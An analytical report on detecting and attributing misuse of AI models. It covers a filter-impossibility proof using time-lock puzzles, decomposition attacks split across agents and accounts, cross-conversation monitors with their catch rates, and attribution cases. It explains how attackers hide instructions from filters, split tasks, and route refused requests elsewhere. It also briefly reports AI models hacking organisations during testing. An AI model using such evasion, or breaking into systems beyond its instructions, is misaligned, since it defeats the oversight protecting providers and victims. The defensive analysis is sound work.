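Whether to allow a request like the penetration tester's depends on who is asking and with what authority. Filters can't find that information in the text, so adding more of them doesn't prevent the mistake.

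The access programmes for vetted researchers and security professionals supply some of it, but someone else may be using a verified account. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved the use of business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring the account for abnormal behaviour.

### A proof about cheap filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter can both run much faster than the model and reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message from anyone who hasn't done a set amount of computation.

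The puzzle in the proof uses a number n, which is the product of two secret primes p and q. The solver has to find

r^(2^t) mod n

meaning the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Without the primes, the solver has to square r, keep the remainder, square that, and so on t times. Extra computers don't help much, because each step needs the result of the one before. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

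For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77. The slow route takes ten squarings and ends at 16. The shortcut reduces 2^10 = 1,024 to 4 modulo 60, then computes 2^4, which is also 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, a person can set a puzzle almost instantly and choose how long it will take everyone else to solve it.

In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction with such a puzzle and hides it in a prompt that looks like any harmless one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter has too little time to solve it and so can't detect the hidden instruction.

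The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. The filter must be significantly faster than the model and lack full access to the model's internals. Harmless prompts must also be varied enough to hide a message in. The most restrictive condition is that the model looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues construct a model specially to do this, and they acknowledge that the behaviour may be contrived.

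If the cryptographic assumption holds, nobody can build a low-compute external filter that catches every harmful prompt for every possible model, and a vendor that promises one is promising too much. But the theorem doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT behaves like the model in the proof. It also doesn't estimate how many real attacks a filter misses, so a low-compute filter could still stop nearly all of them.

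The theorem also doesn't cover classifiers that read a model's activations, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do, though it doesn't prove that these would succeed. It doesn't rule out a filter that uses as much computation as the model, either. Ball and colleagues object that a company with a filter that powerful, if it could trust it, might as well use the filter in place of the model. That is a reasonable point about general use, but a company might still pay to run such a filter for a few very dangerous subjects.

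A separate theorem about filters on answers is stronger in one way, since it applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. But it covers only cases where the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. If an ordinary classifier can recognise a dangerous laboratory protocol, the theorem does not rule out blocking it.

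Ball and colleagues defend such abstract results by pointing out that weaknesses that look artificial sometimes become real. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone is exploiting chatbots this way.

### A harmful project in harmless pieces

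A more practical problem is that a person can divide a harmful project into questions that are harmless on their own. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who sought remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants often do. A filter that allows those requests is working correctly, and a stricter one would mostly block honest applicants.

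*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker can gain by splitting up a hacking task. The experiment used agents, language models that work in a loop and can use tools such as a command line. A weaker model solved none of a set of difficult security exercises by itself. It solved between 37% and 40% of them when it directed several copies of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, to supply the skill it lacked. None of the copies saw the whole task or was told what the work was for.

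An ordinary monitor, which judged each conversation separately, caught nearly every attack split up within one conversation. It caught about 20% when the pieces were spread across accounts, with a similar false-alarm rate.

Attackers already spread their work across agents and sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

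### Comparing conversations with each other

A monitor can catch such a project only if it considers the pieces together. Brown and colleagues built one that does this while the conversations are still going on. An offline monitor could follow the same steps with more time for each:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second program converts the conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that conversations about similar things get similar lists.
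3. The system compares this list with those of earlier conversations from all accounts and groups the conversation with the most similar ones.
4. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or if several moderately suspicious conversations have collected in the group, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Comparing every conversation with every other would be far too slow for live traffic, so the system compares each new conversation only with a summary of each group. Very few requests reach the last step, and about 99% of traffic is hardly delayed.

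The researchers hid attacks in a large number of harmless conversations and compared their system with the ordinary monitor.

| Harmless conversations for each attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
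| 100 | Across conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is real but fairly small. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so some caught attacks may have got quite far. The false alarm rate of 1.47% is also far too high for a large service, because a million harmless conversations would lead to 14,700 refusals. Harmful conversations on a real service are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. They write that their monitor helps with distributed misuse but doesn't solve it.

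Six testers with full knowledge of how the system worked spent two months attacking it. The system also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreak attempts. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variants of the same attack, even after switching accounts, so the system groups their attempts together. New accounts are therefore less useful for getting around a suspension than the earlier calculation implies.

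Even a monitor that recognises a split-up project may flag it too early or too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested the timing of 17 monitor configurations. For each harmful conversation, the paper marks a window that opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one example, an agent drafts an email to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords, and sends them to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that still looks legitimate, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data had gone.

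The best monitors reached an AUC of 0.95 on split-up tasks, but all of them were poor at placing their first flag inside the window. AUC, the usual measure, counts a flag anywhere in the conversation, so a monitor can score highly and still be of little use for stopping an attack in progress. The test conversations were simulated, and each took place in a single session. Flagging an attack in time is probably harder still when the pieces come from several accounts.

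### Records, linked accounts and reviewers

Comparing requests requires stored records, which is why Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicts that the rule will be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors don't follow. Anthropic still calls the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. A company has little reason to invent a safety need that could drive customers away, so this claim is fairly credible.

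OpenAI acknowledges this problem in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which says that its existing safeguards for customers with zero data retention look at each interaction separately. Their replacement, Private Safety Processing, still needs stored conversations, but only automated systems read them, wherever they are stored. OpenAI's staff learn what type of activity was flagged and how severe it was, but don't see the text. In exceptional cases, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

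If data is stored for only a limited time, such as 30 days, a year-long project is only partly visible unless the monitor keeps some record of earlier suspicions.

The provider also has to know which accounts belong together. Login details, timing and network routes give clues, but they can mislead. The provider may fail to connect two accounts of one attacker, so that each half of the attack looks harmless, or it may wrongly connect strangers, whose unrelated questions may then look like a plot.

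*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem remains even for an ideal defender that remembers every request and knows exactly what each answer would contribute to a harmful task. Such a defender still can't see what people do with the answers afterwards. If three accounts each ask a harmless question, the records look the same whether the accounts belong to three strangers or one person.

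Such a defender can still do well if honest people who ask these questions have long-standing, recognisable accounts, since it can then be more suspicious of new ones. If honest people also use new accounts, it can't block the attacker without blocking them too. Even when honest people have recognisable accounts, the defender loses its advantage once attackers can retry and see which requests go through. If it may block only a small share of honest requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the retries increase.

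Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks. They allowed each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest users.

This looks much worse than the results of Brown and colleagues, but the conditions were also harder. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary programming and web tasks, so a group of related suspicious requests stood out. In the study by Sun and colleagues, many honest users asked for the same pieces the attacker needed. The study also included only tasks that an attacker can divide entirely into permitted requests. The filter can still stop a project that needs even one answer it would refuse to everybody.

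Sun and colleagues propose remedies that go beyond analysing text. A provider could check identities to link accounts reliably, make each new identity cost something, or control how people use the answers. The first two would also make suspension more effective. But identity checks reduce privacy and shut out some honest users, and none of these measures covers the parts of a project that someone sends to another company's model.

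Cross-request monitoring is also slow, because a pattern appears only after several requests have arrived, and by then the provider has already answered the first ones. The delay matters more for an afternoon's data theft than for a months-long weapons project.

Finally, people have to review the results. Anthropic writes that even as automated review improves, human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. OpenAI limits its in-depth investigations to a small number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, because human review takes so much time. At five minutes each, reviewing the 14,700 false alarms in the earlier example would take 1,225 hours for every million conversations. A provider therefore has to set the monitor's threshold partly by how many reviewers it has, and if the team is small, some real attacks will fall below that threshold.

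## From a flagged conversation to a named culprit

Even after a reviewer confirms that a flagged conversation is misuse, the provider often doesn't know who did it. Attribution, or identifying who was responsible, depends on several separate claims, and the provider usually has evidence for only some of them.

### Five claims in one accusation

Suppose a provider announces that a foreign government's hackers used its model to attack a bank. The announcement is true only if the flagged text was harmful, a particular account sent it, particular people controlled that account, and those people meant harm and were acting for the government.

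| Claim | Evidence needed | Who usually holds it | Common ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is harmful | The full conversation and an expert's reading of it | Provider, or a deployer that keeps logs | Honest and harmful work use the same words |
| This account sent it | The key or login, the time, the network address | Provider for the key, deployer for the individual login | Many users share one gateway key |
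| This person controlled the account | Identity documents, payment records, internet subscriber records | Provider, payment firms, internet companies, police | Stolen keys, resold access, false identities |
| The person meant harm | Instructions, plans, authorisation, what the person did with the answers | Provider for the instructions; employers, victims and police for the rest | An honest purpose, or an AI agent that exceeded its instructions |
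| The person acted for a group or a state | Orders, payments, links to known operations | Security firms, police, intelligence services | Shared tools, imitation, private motives that resemble official ones |

The payment firm has a record of whose card paid for the account, and the police can demand that record, but neither normally sees the conversation. The provider does, but it rarely sees what happened afterwards.

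Doubt also accumulates from one claim to the next. If an investigator thinks each claim is 90% likely, given that the ones above it in the table are true, the chance that all five are true is

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

So an investigator who is fairly sure at every step would still be wrong about the whole accusation two times in five.

Investigators can sometimes link activity to a group by recognising its servers, without identifying anyone who works there. Outsiders can also supply a name that investigators lack. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers an account in the Central African Republic that produced pro-Russian radio content. Anthropic found the account after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and the researchers independently confirmed who was involved.

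### When the account points to the wrong person

Software that uses a model identifies itself with an API key, a long password that it sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key looks like its owner in the provider's records. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software switched between the keys to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic says a stolen key gives a thief free computing, something to sell, and "cover". If Anthropic had named the account holders as the attackers, it would have blamed the victims of the key theft.

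Resold access causes a different error. One account used to help write a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A reviewer who assumed the account had one user would have attributed all those messages to a single suspect.

The person who writes a request may not know they are using Claude. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its customers to Claude over ten days. It used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded camera footage of a person under surveillance. That request came through an account that appeared to be in one country but was controlled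 by a company in another, and the customer thought a different model was answering.

Deployers create a milder version of this problem for ordinary reasons. The software company that sells the coding assistant may send all its customers' requests through a gateway with a single key. Unless the company passes on some identifier for each user, the requests all appear to Anthropic to come from one high-volume customer.

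The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers. One person in Bangladesh, described in the September report, rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, while the reseller's single account served more than a dozen people. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number of people behind them could be well below or well above 832.

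Users' statements about themselves can help identify them, but can also mislead. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid behind foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. But their operators named their own institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic checked these against public sources. Another user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic believes this user was linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer, but says it cannot attribute the work to a specific entity.

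When an AI agent carries out an attack, it may be that nobody intended it. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found these break-ins after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If the same thing happened on a customer's account, the record of commands could look like a deliberate attack by the customer. The provider can often check whether it was deliberate, because the conversation contains the instructions the agent received. But if those instructions came from another program, the conversation may not show what a person told that program to do.

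### Fifty targets and two students

The September report describes at length the operation mentioned earlier, which targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic tracks it as GTG-10007. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for people or groups that abuse AI.

The text and the operators' actions leave little doubt about harm. The operators took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. They also had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

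The evidence about the people is also unusually specific. Anthropic describes them as Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, Hunan, and identifies two as computing undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another company, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned this. The applicant might well have discussed the interview with a chatbot, but that is a guess.

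Anthropic calls the operation "espionage" but names no state sponsor. Some evidence suggests there was one. Thirteen agents collected foreign military documents and similar public material on a schedule, and Anthropic judged that the selection matched state intelligence priorities. The operators also scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia.

Other details fit a private motive at least as well. When the operators broke into systems by hand, all their victims were in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. An operator's private collection held working exploits that could be sold or used to impress an employer. The operators could have been contractors, ambitious students or both. Anthropic was right to leave the question of a sponsor open, though many readers will take "espionage" to mean that a government was involved.

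Press coverage can simplify these distinctions. CyberScoop, a security news site, refers to an "exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". Anthropic identified only two of the operators as undergraduates and didn't give the size of the group.

Anthropic makes a stronger attribution for GTG-20006, which it ties to Russian state espionage. It had more evidence, including targets concentrated in Ukraine's government, army and drone industry, and public reporting that links the group to a known Russian operation called Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had also described the group's method of attacking hotel guests in July 2026, so some of the evidence came from outside Claude.

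But Anthropic also writes that an attack's sophistication, which investigators have long used as a clue, is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI now lets individuals do work that used to take a state's resources. The remaining clues, such as shared servers, payments and the choice of victims, mostly come from outside the conversation.

### A grant application that didn't settle intent

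In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The researchers would have looked for mutations that made the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. They would have engineered these mutations into the virus, then passed it repeatedly through live animals, keeping the variants that caused the worst disease.

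The proposal was dangerous, but it didn't show that anybody wanted a weapon. Anthropic accepts that similar work could lead to better vaccines and treatments. Anthropic was suspicious partly because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute.

Investigators then looked beyond the application and found a platform that provided AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform routed traffic through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. Its developers had also built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

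These findings show that the developers deliberately evaded Anthropic's rules, but they give much less evidence of what the virologists wanted. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has an obvious innocent reason to use such a platform. Anthropic's own figures support an innocent explanation. In 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

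Later evidence didn't resolve the question. The research continued after the bans, and Claude helped edit documents about it through the same platform. These documents described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, whereas the original proposal was for a gain of function. The researchers may have changed their plans, or only the wording. To find out which, someone would have to compare the documents with the laboratory's records and samples, which Anthropic doesn't have.

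Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries in its five biology cases, and writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In the chikungunya case, the evidence for state support is stronger than the evidence for harmful intent. Anthropic describes the grant as state-sponsored, but governments also pay for vaccine research.

Even a scientist's honest account of their work might not establish the programme's purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

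Anthropic also argues that sophisticated actors hide their intent behind plausible civilian research. That is probably true, but it is a risky rule for judging individuals. If investigators treat an openly harmful request as evidence of guilt and an innocent-looking one as evidence of concealment, nothing a researcher writes can clear them. A fair investigation must allow some evidence to count in the suspect's favour, such as a biosafety committee's approval or published results that match the application.

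### GTG-1002 and the Chinese state

Anthropic's most disputed attribution concerns GTG-1002, an operation it detected in September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent.

Anthropic has expressed different degrees of certainty about who was behind the espionage campaign it reported in 2025. In the short version of *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it assesses "with high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. In the full report, it states this as a fact. In its September 2026 report, it calls the same operation "suspected" state-sponsored, though this last change may be careless wording rather than a retreat.

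The full 13-page report mostly describes how the attack worked. It contains no evidence for the link to China, and in it Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how it identified the hackers. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, objected to "accusations made without evidence".

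Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained some of the reasoning in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He mentioned overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and thought the targets matched the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to be inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't reveal everything that pointed to China.

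The value of each clue depends on how much more likely it would be if a state group were responsible than if somebody else were:

odds after = odds before × P(clue | state group) / P(clue | someone else)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of Chinese state hacking teams keep office hours, and so do 60% of the private Chinese groups that might have run the same operation. Office hours would then be 1.5 times as likely from a state team as from a private group, which would raise an investigator's confidence that a state was involved from 50% to only 60%. The holiday is good evidence about the country but similarly weak evidence about the sponsor, since private companies close for holidays too.

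A server that only one state group had ever used would be much stronger evidence. Klein may mean something like that by overlapping infrastructure, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing which servers overlapped and who else had access to them. The private evidence could entirely justify high confidence, but the published evidence doesn't.

### What outside analysts missed

Many critics focused on indicators of compromise, the technical traces an attack leaves. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that these include the attackers' tools and the computers they worked from. Other organisations can search their own systems for the same traces. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002, so a company Anthropic hadn't contacted had no way to check whether it was a victim. Murray contrasts this with a report by US and allied cyber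 agencies on Chinese state-sponsored espionage, which included detailed indicators.

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that Anthropic's report had no indicators and no "attribution hint". These are separate omissions, because indicators mainly help other people confirm that an attack happened and find further victims. They support a claim about the attacker only when somebody can connect them to a known group, so Anthropic could have published a list of server addresses and still left the link to China unexplained.

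Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that it had information-sharing agreements with. He said only that the company didn't want to share them with the general public. Withholding them can be justified, because publishing indicators shows attackers which servers to abandon and can expose victims. But that doesn't explain why no outside organisation with access to the indicators publicly vouched for the conclusion. The news site BleepingComputer also asked for technical information and received no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

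SC Media, a security trade publication, says accusations against a state usually rest on technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies. It adds that these can take time, because victims have their own investigations to finish and governments coordinate before they name another country.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt. She found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested they wanted to be seen. Anthropic's later cases weaken this objection. One Chinese defence researcher used Claude alongside a model hosted on an internal network, and Chinese AI companies went to great trouble to get access. Apparently Claude was useful enough to be worth the risk, although this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

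Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models. Meta competed with Anthropic, so LeCun had an interest too. Both companies' motives are a good reason to want somebody else to check the evidence, but they don't show who attacked the thirty organisations.

The qualifications had mostly disappeared by the time the claim reached Congress. On 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic to testify. The invitation attributed the finding to the company's report but described the group as state-sponsored without giving a confidence level. On a disclosure form for the December hearing, Graham (2025), who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, referred to "the CCP-sponsored cyberespionage campaign" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). CyberScoop's article opened by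 saying that Anthropic claimed at least 30 organisations had been breached, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and a few successful breaches.

### How others report

In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI classified attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, according to The Stack. This lets defenders compare the behaviour with known attacks, but it doesn't identify the attackers, because many groups use the same techniques. OpenAI also gave specific examples of what its models had produced, such as basic prototypes for controlling infected computers, which makes it easier to judge how much help the attackers got.

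The same month, the security firm Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a group it calls UTA0388. Volexity had the opposite problem from Anthropic, because it could study the attacks but not the conversations. It had to infer the group's use of a language model from signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. Volexity expressed high confidence but warned that no single piece of evidence could be conclusive. Combining a security firm's evidence with a provider's records would make a much stronger case than either alone.

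Google may be better placed than most AI companies to connect a suspicious prompt to a known attacker, because its threat intelligence work extends well beyond misuse of one chatbot. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), the head of Google Threat Intelligence Group told a House subcommittee that her team defends Google, its users and its customers by building a picture of the threats they face. Readers still need to see any such connection before they can assess it.

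Anthropic's practice has improved since GTG-1002. The September 2026 report includes server addresses and domain names for many operations, though not for the one in Hunan. Anthropic also often states the limits of its evidence. For example, it traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency through their shared infrastructure, but wrote that it couldn't confirm which customers had paid for the articles and had found no evidence of government direction. It also couldn't verify a claim by Russian developers of a drone swarm that they had Ministry of Defence funding, and judged them to be freelancers.

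Governments can also draw finer distinctions than "state-sponsored". In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused four Chinese AI developers of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies believed this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker accusation than saying the government ordered or paid for the operation. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded.

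### What the June shutdown revealed about users

In June 2026, a group linked to China was suspected of having used the Fable 5 bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic disputed this. Once Anthropic had Amazon's report, it could search stored conversations for the bypass. Even a clear match would have shown only that somebody used it, and linking that person to China would have required evidence about the account.

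In the September report, Anthropic writes that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models through August. This is evidence against the suspicion, but it comes from the company under suspicion and covers only what its investigators detected. The report does describe one Chinese company, the AI developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), trying to extract Fable's cyber skills through distillation and giving up after the safeguards interfered. That doesn't confirm the suspicion, because distilling the model is different from using the bypass to attack someone.

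The shutdown showed how little a provider may know about its users, because Anthropic couldn't check their nationality in real time. A network address gives an approximate location at best, and a VPN can hide the real one. Even a correct location wouldn't have been enough, since the government's ban also covered foreigners inside the United States.

Anthropic's claims to have identified Chinese or Russian operators are consistent with this, because investigators can spend weeks on a few accounts and combine evidence from language, working hours, infrastructure and public records. Anthropic took ten days to map GTG-1002. No provider can investigate millions of users this way before each answer. A nationality in a threat report is therefore an investigator's conclusion rather than a detail from the sign-up form.

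Identity checks would help somewhat. Anthropic can now ask users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. A successful check is good evidence that a real person showed a real document, but weaker evidence about who typed a request three weeks later, because that person may have sold the account or had the key stolen. Failure is also ambiguous, since some people don't want to hand over a passport.

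Criminals can also get around identity checks. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that stole from hotel-booking and financial companies, ran software that completed automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, then saved the verified accounts for later. It also sent victims to fake verification sites that passed everything on to the real one, so the victims completed a genuine check while the group captured their documents and logged-in sessions. An investigator who relied on that check would wrongly identify the victim as the culprit.

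### What a filter's log can support

Suppose the coding assistant's provider finds 60 flagged requests in a week about the servers of 40 unrelated companies. The filter's log records each request's arrival time, the key used to send it, its score and whether the system blocked it. From this log alone, the provider can truthfully write: "Between 1 and 7 September, our filter flagged 60 requests sent with this customer's key."

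Sixty flags don't yet establish 60 attempts at misuse, because most of the flags may be false. A reviewer who reads the requests may find that 45 asked for working exploits. That still wouldn't show whether they came from one customer of the software company, several customers or a thief who had copied the key. The deployer's login records could narrow this down. If they point to one customer, that customer may be a security firm with forty contracts.

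The provider doesn't have to resolve all of this before it acts. It can block a request because of what the text asks for, and it can suspend a key because somebody is using it to break the rules, even if the key's owner is innocent. An apology and a new key can repair much of the damage from a mistaken suspension. A public accusation is much harder to take back, so a provider that names a person needs evidence of who was using the key and what they intended. If it also names a government, it needs evidence connecting that person to the government.

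## How providers and deployers divide the work

A provider such as Anthropic sees traffic from many customers, so it can notice the same attack at several companies and retrain a filter in response, but it knows little about any one user. A deployer can't change the model and sees only its own traffic, but it knows who its users are, what their jobs involve, which databases the AI system can open, and what use is normal in its business.

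Many deployers rent Claude through a third company's cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock, and that company may then do part of the monitoring. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which cover Amazon's cloud business before November 2026, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review what a classifier flags, but AWS doesn't share the stored text with Anthropic, the model's developer.

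### One chatbot and three kinds of misuse

Suppose an insurance company gives its 3,000 employees a chatbot that runs on Fable 5.1. Employees sign in with their work accounts, their requests pass through the company's gateway, and the chatbot can look up clients in a database.

An employee of the insurer asks how to make a virus more infectious. Anthropic's biology filter is most likely to catch this, because specialists helped write its policy, while a general-purpose filter at the gateway may catch it only if it is plainly worded. Either filter can block the request. Afterwards, Anthropic has at most the text of the request and the insurer's API key. The insurer can look up the employee's name and ask what the question was for, but it probably employs nobody who can judge how dangerous an answer would have been.

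A second employee is about to leave for a competitor and asks for a list of every client with a large policy, including phone numbers and renewal dates. Insurers make lists like this all the time, so a filter that reads only the text has no basis for flagging the request. But the insurer knows that this employee works in building maintenance. It can also prevent the theft without detecting misuse or guessing anyone's intent, by letting the chatbot open only the records that the employee could already open.

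In the third case, a criminal hijacks an account. If the criminal has an employee's password, the requests still pass through the gateway, and the insurer can notice a sign-in from an unfamiliar country and disable the login. But if the criminal has copied the gateway's API key and sends requests directly to the provider, the gateway records nothing, and the insurer may first learn of it from the bill. Only the provider or the cloud company can see this traffic, and Help Net Security points out that requests sent with a stolen key look ordinary when viewed individually.

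| | Weapons question | Data theft by an employee | Hijacked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Provider's specialist filter; the gateway may catch plain wording | Deployer, which knows the employee's job | Deployer if the thief uses a login; provider or cloud company if the thief uses a copied key |
| Block | Either | Deployer, through database permissions | Deployer disables the login or replaces the key; provider can suspend the key |
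| Investigate | Deployer identifies the person; provider judges the danger | Deployer | Both, by comparing login records with traffic on the key |
| Report | Either can go to the police, but usually only the deployer can give a name | Deployer tells the data protection authority and, in serious cases, the clients | Deployer tells the provider and affected clients; provider can warn other customers |

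### Gaps between the two

The insurer's gateway, like the coding assistant's, probably sends every request with one key. Suppose each employee makes ten requests a day, or 30,000 in total, and a thief with one employee's password adds 200. Traffic on the key rises by only 0.7%, which nobody would notice. If the gateway attached a separate identifier for each user, the provider would see one user go from 10 requests to 210.

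The identifier can be a random code that only the insurer can match to a name, so employees lose little privacy. It also helps when somebody copies the key, because the thief's requests would arrive without a valid code. It gives the provider a milder response than suspending the key for everyone.

A second gap appears when each side assumes the other is filtering. The insurer may believe that Claude's safeguards cover misuse in general, but Anthropic's cyber filters don't cover fraud without malware, and no filter at Anthropic can determine which clients an employee is allowed to look up. The cloud company may leave the records to the customer. According to AWS re:Post's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, logging on Bedrock is off until the customer turns it on. The customer also decides which topics Bedrock's optional guardrails treat as undesirable and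 how strict the guardrails are. A company could therefore run a chatbot for a year with no readable logs and no filter of its own, and find this out only when it needs to investigate something.

The available records also depend on how the company buys the model. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes how business customers can retrieve whole sessions from these two products. Each record contains the prompts, the answers, the tool activity and the user's verified email address, which is almost exactly what an investigator of the client-list theft would want. But the API doesn't cover sessions run through Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, so a company that uses those services needs another source of records.

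Even when a provider detects misuse, its warning may not reach anyone. When AWS suspects abuse, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask for information, and it can suspend customers who don't reply. If that address belongs to an engineer who has left, the insurer could lose its chatbot because no one read the message.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the compromise between monitoring and zero data retention that it had proposed in September. For an eligible customer on Anthropic's own platform, it works roughly as follows:

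1. The customer sets up a workspace for EFS and supplies storage in its own cloud account. It controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log.
2. An employee sends a request, and the usual real-time filters check it. The system then writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage and deletes its temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.
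3. The record stays there for 30 days. During that time, automated software searches the stored traffic for patterns that suggest cyber or biological misuse, stolen credentials, or an AI agent exceeding its instructions.
4. If the software finds one, it creates a file that gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts, but not the prompts or answers. The customer can collect the file from its storage or feed it into the system its security team already uses for alerts. Anthropic gets an alert too.
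5. The customer's staff investigate and report back to Anthropic.

Anthropic calls the file in step 4 a "Safety Case", but "flagged case" would be less confusing, because in safety engineering a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe.

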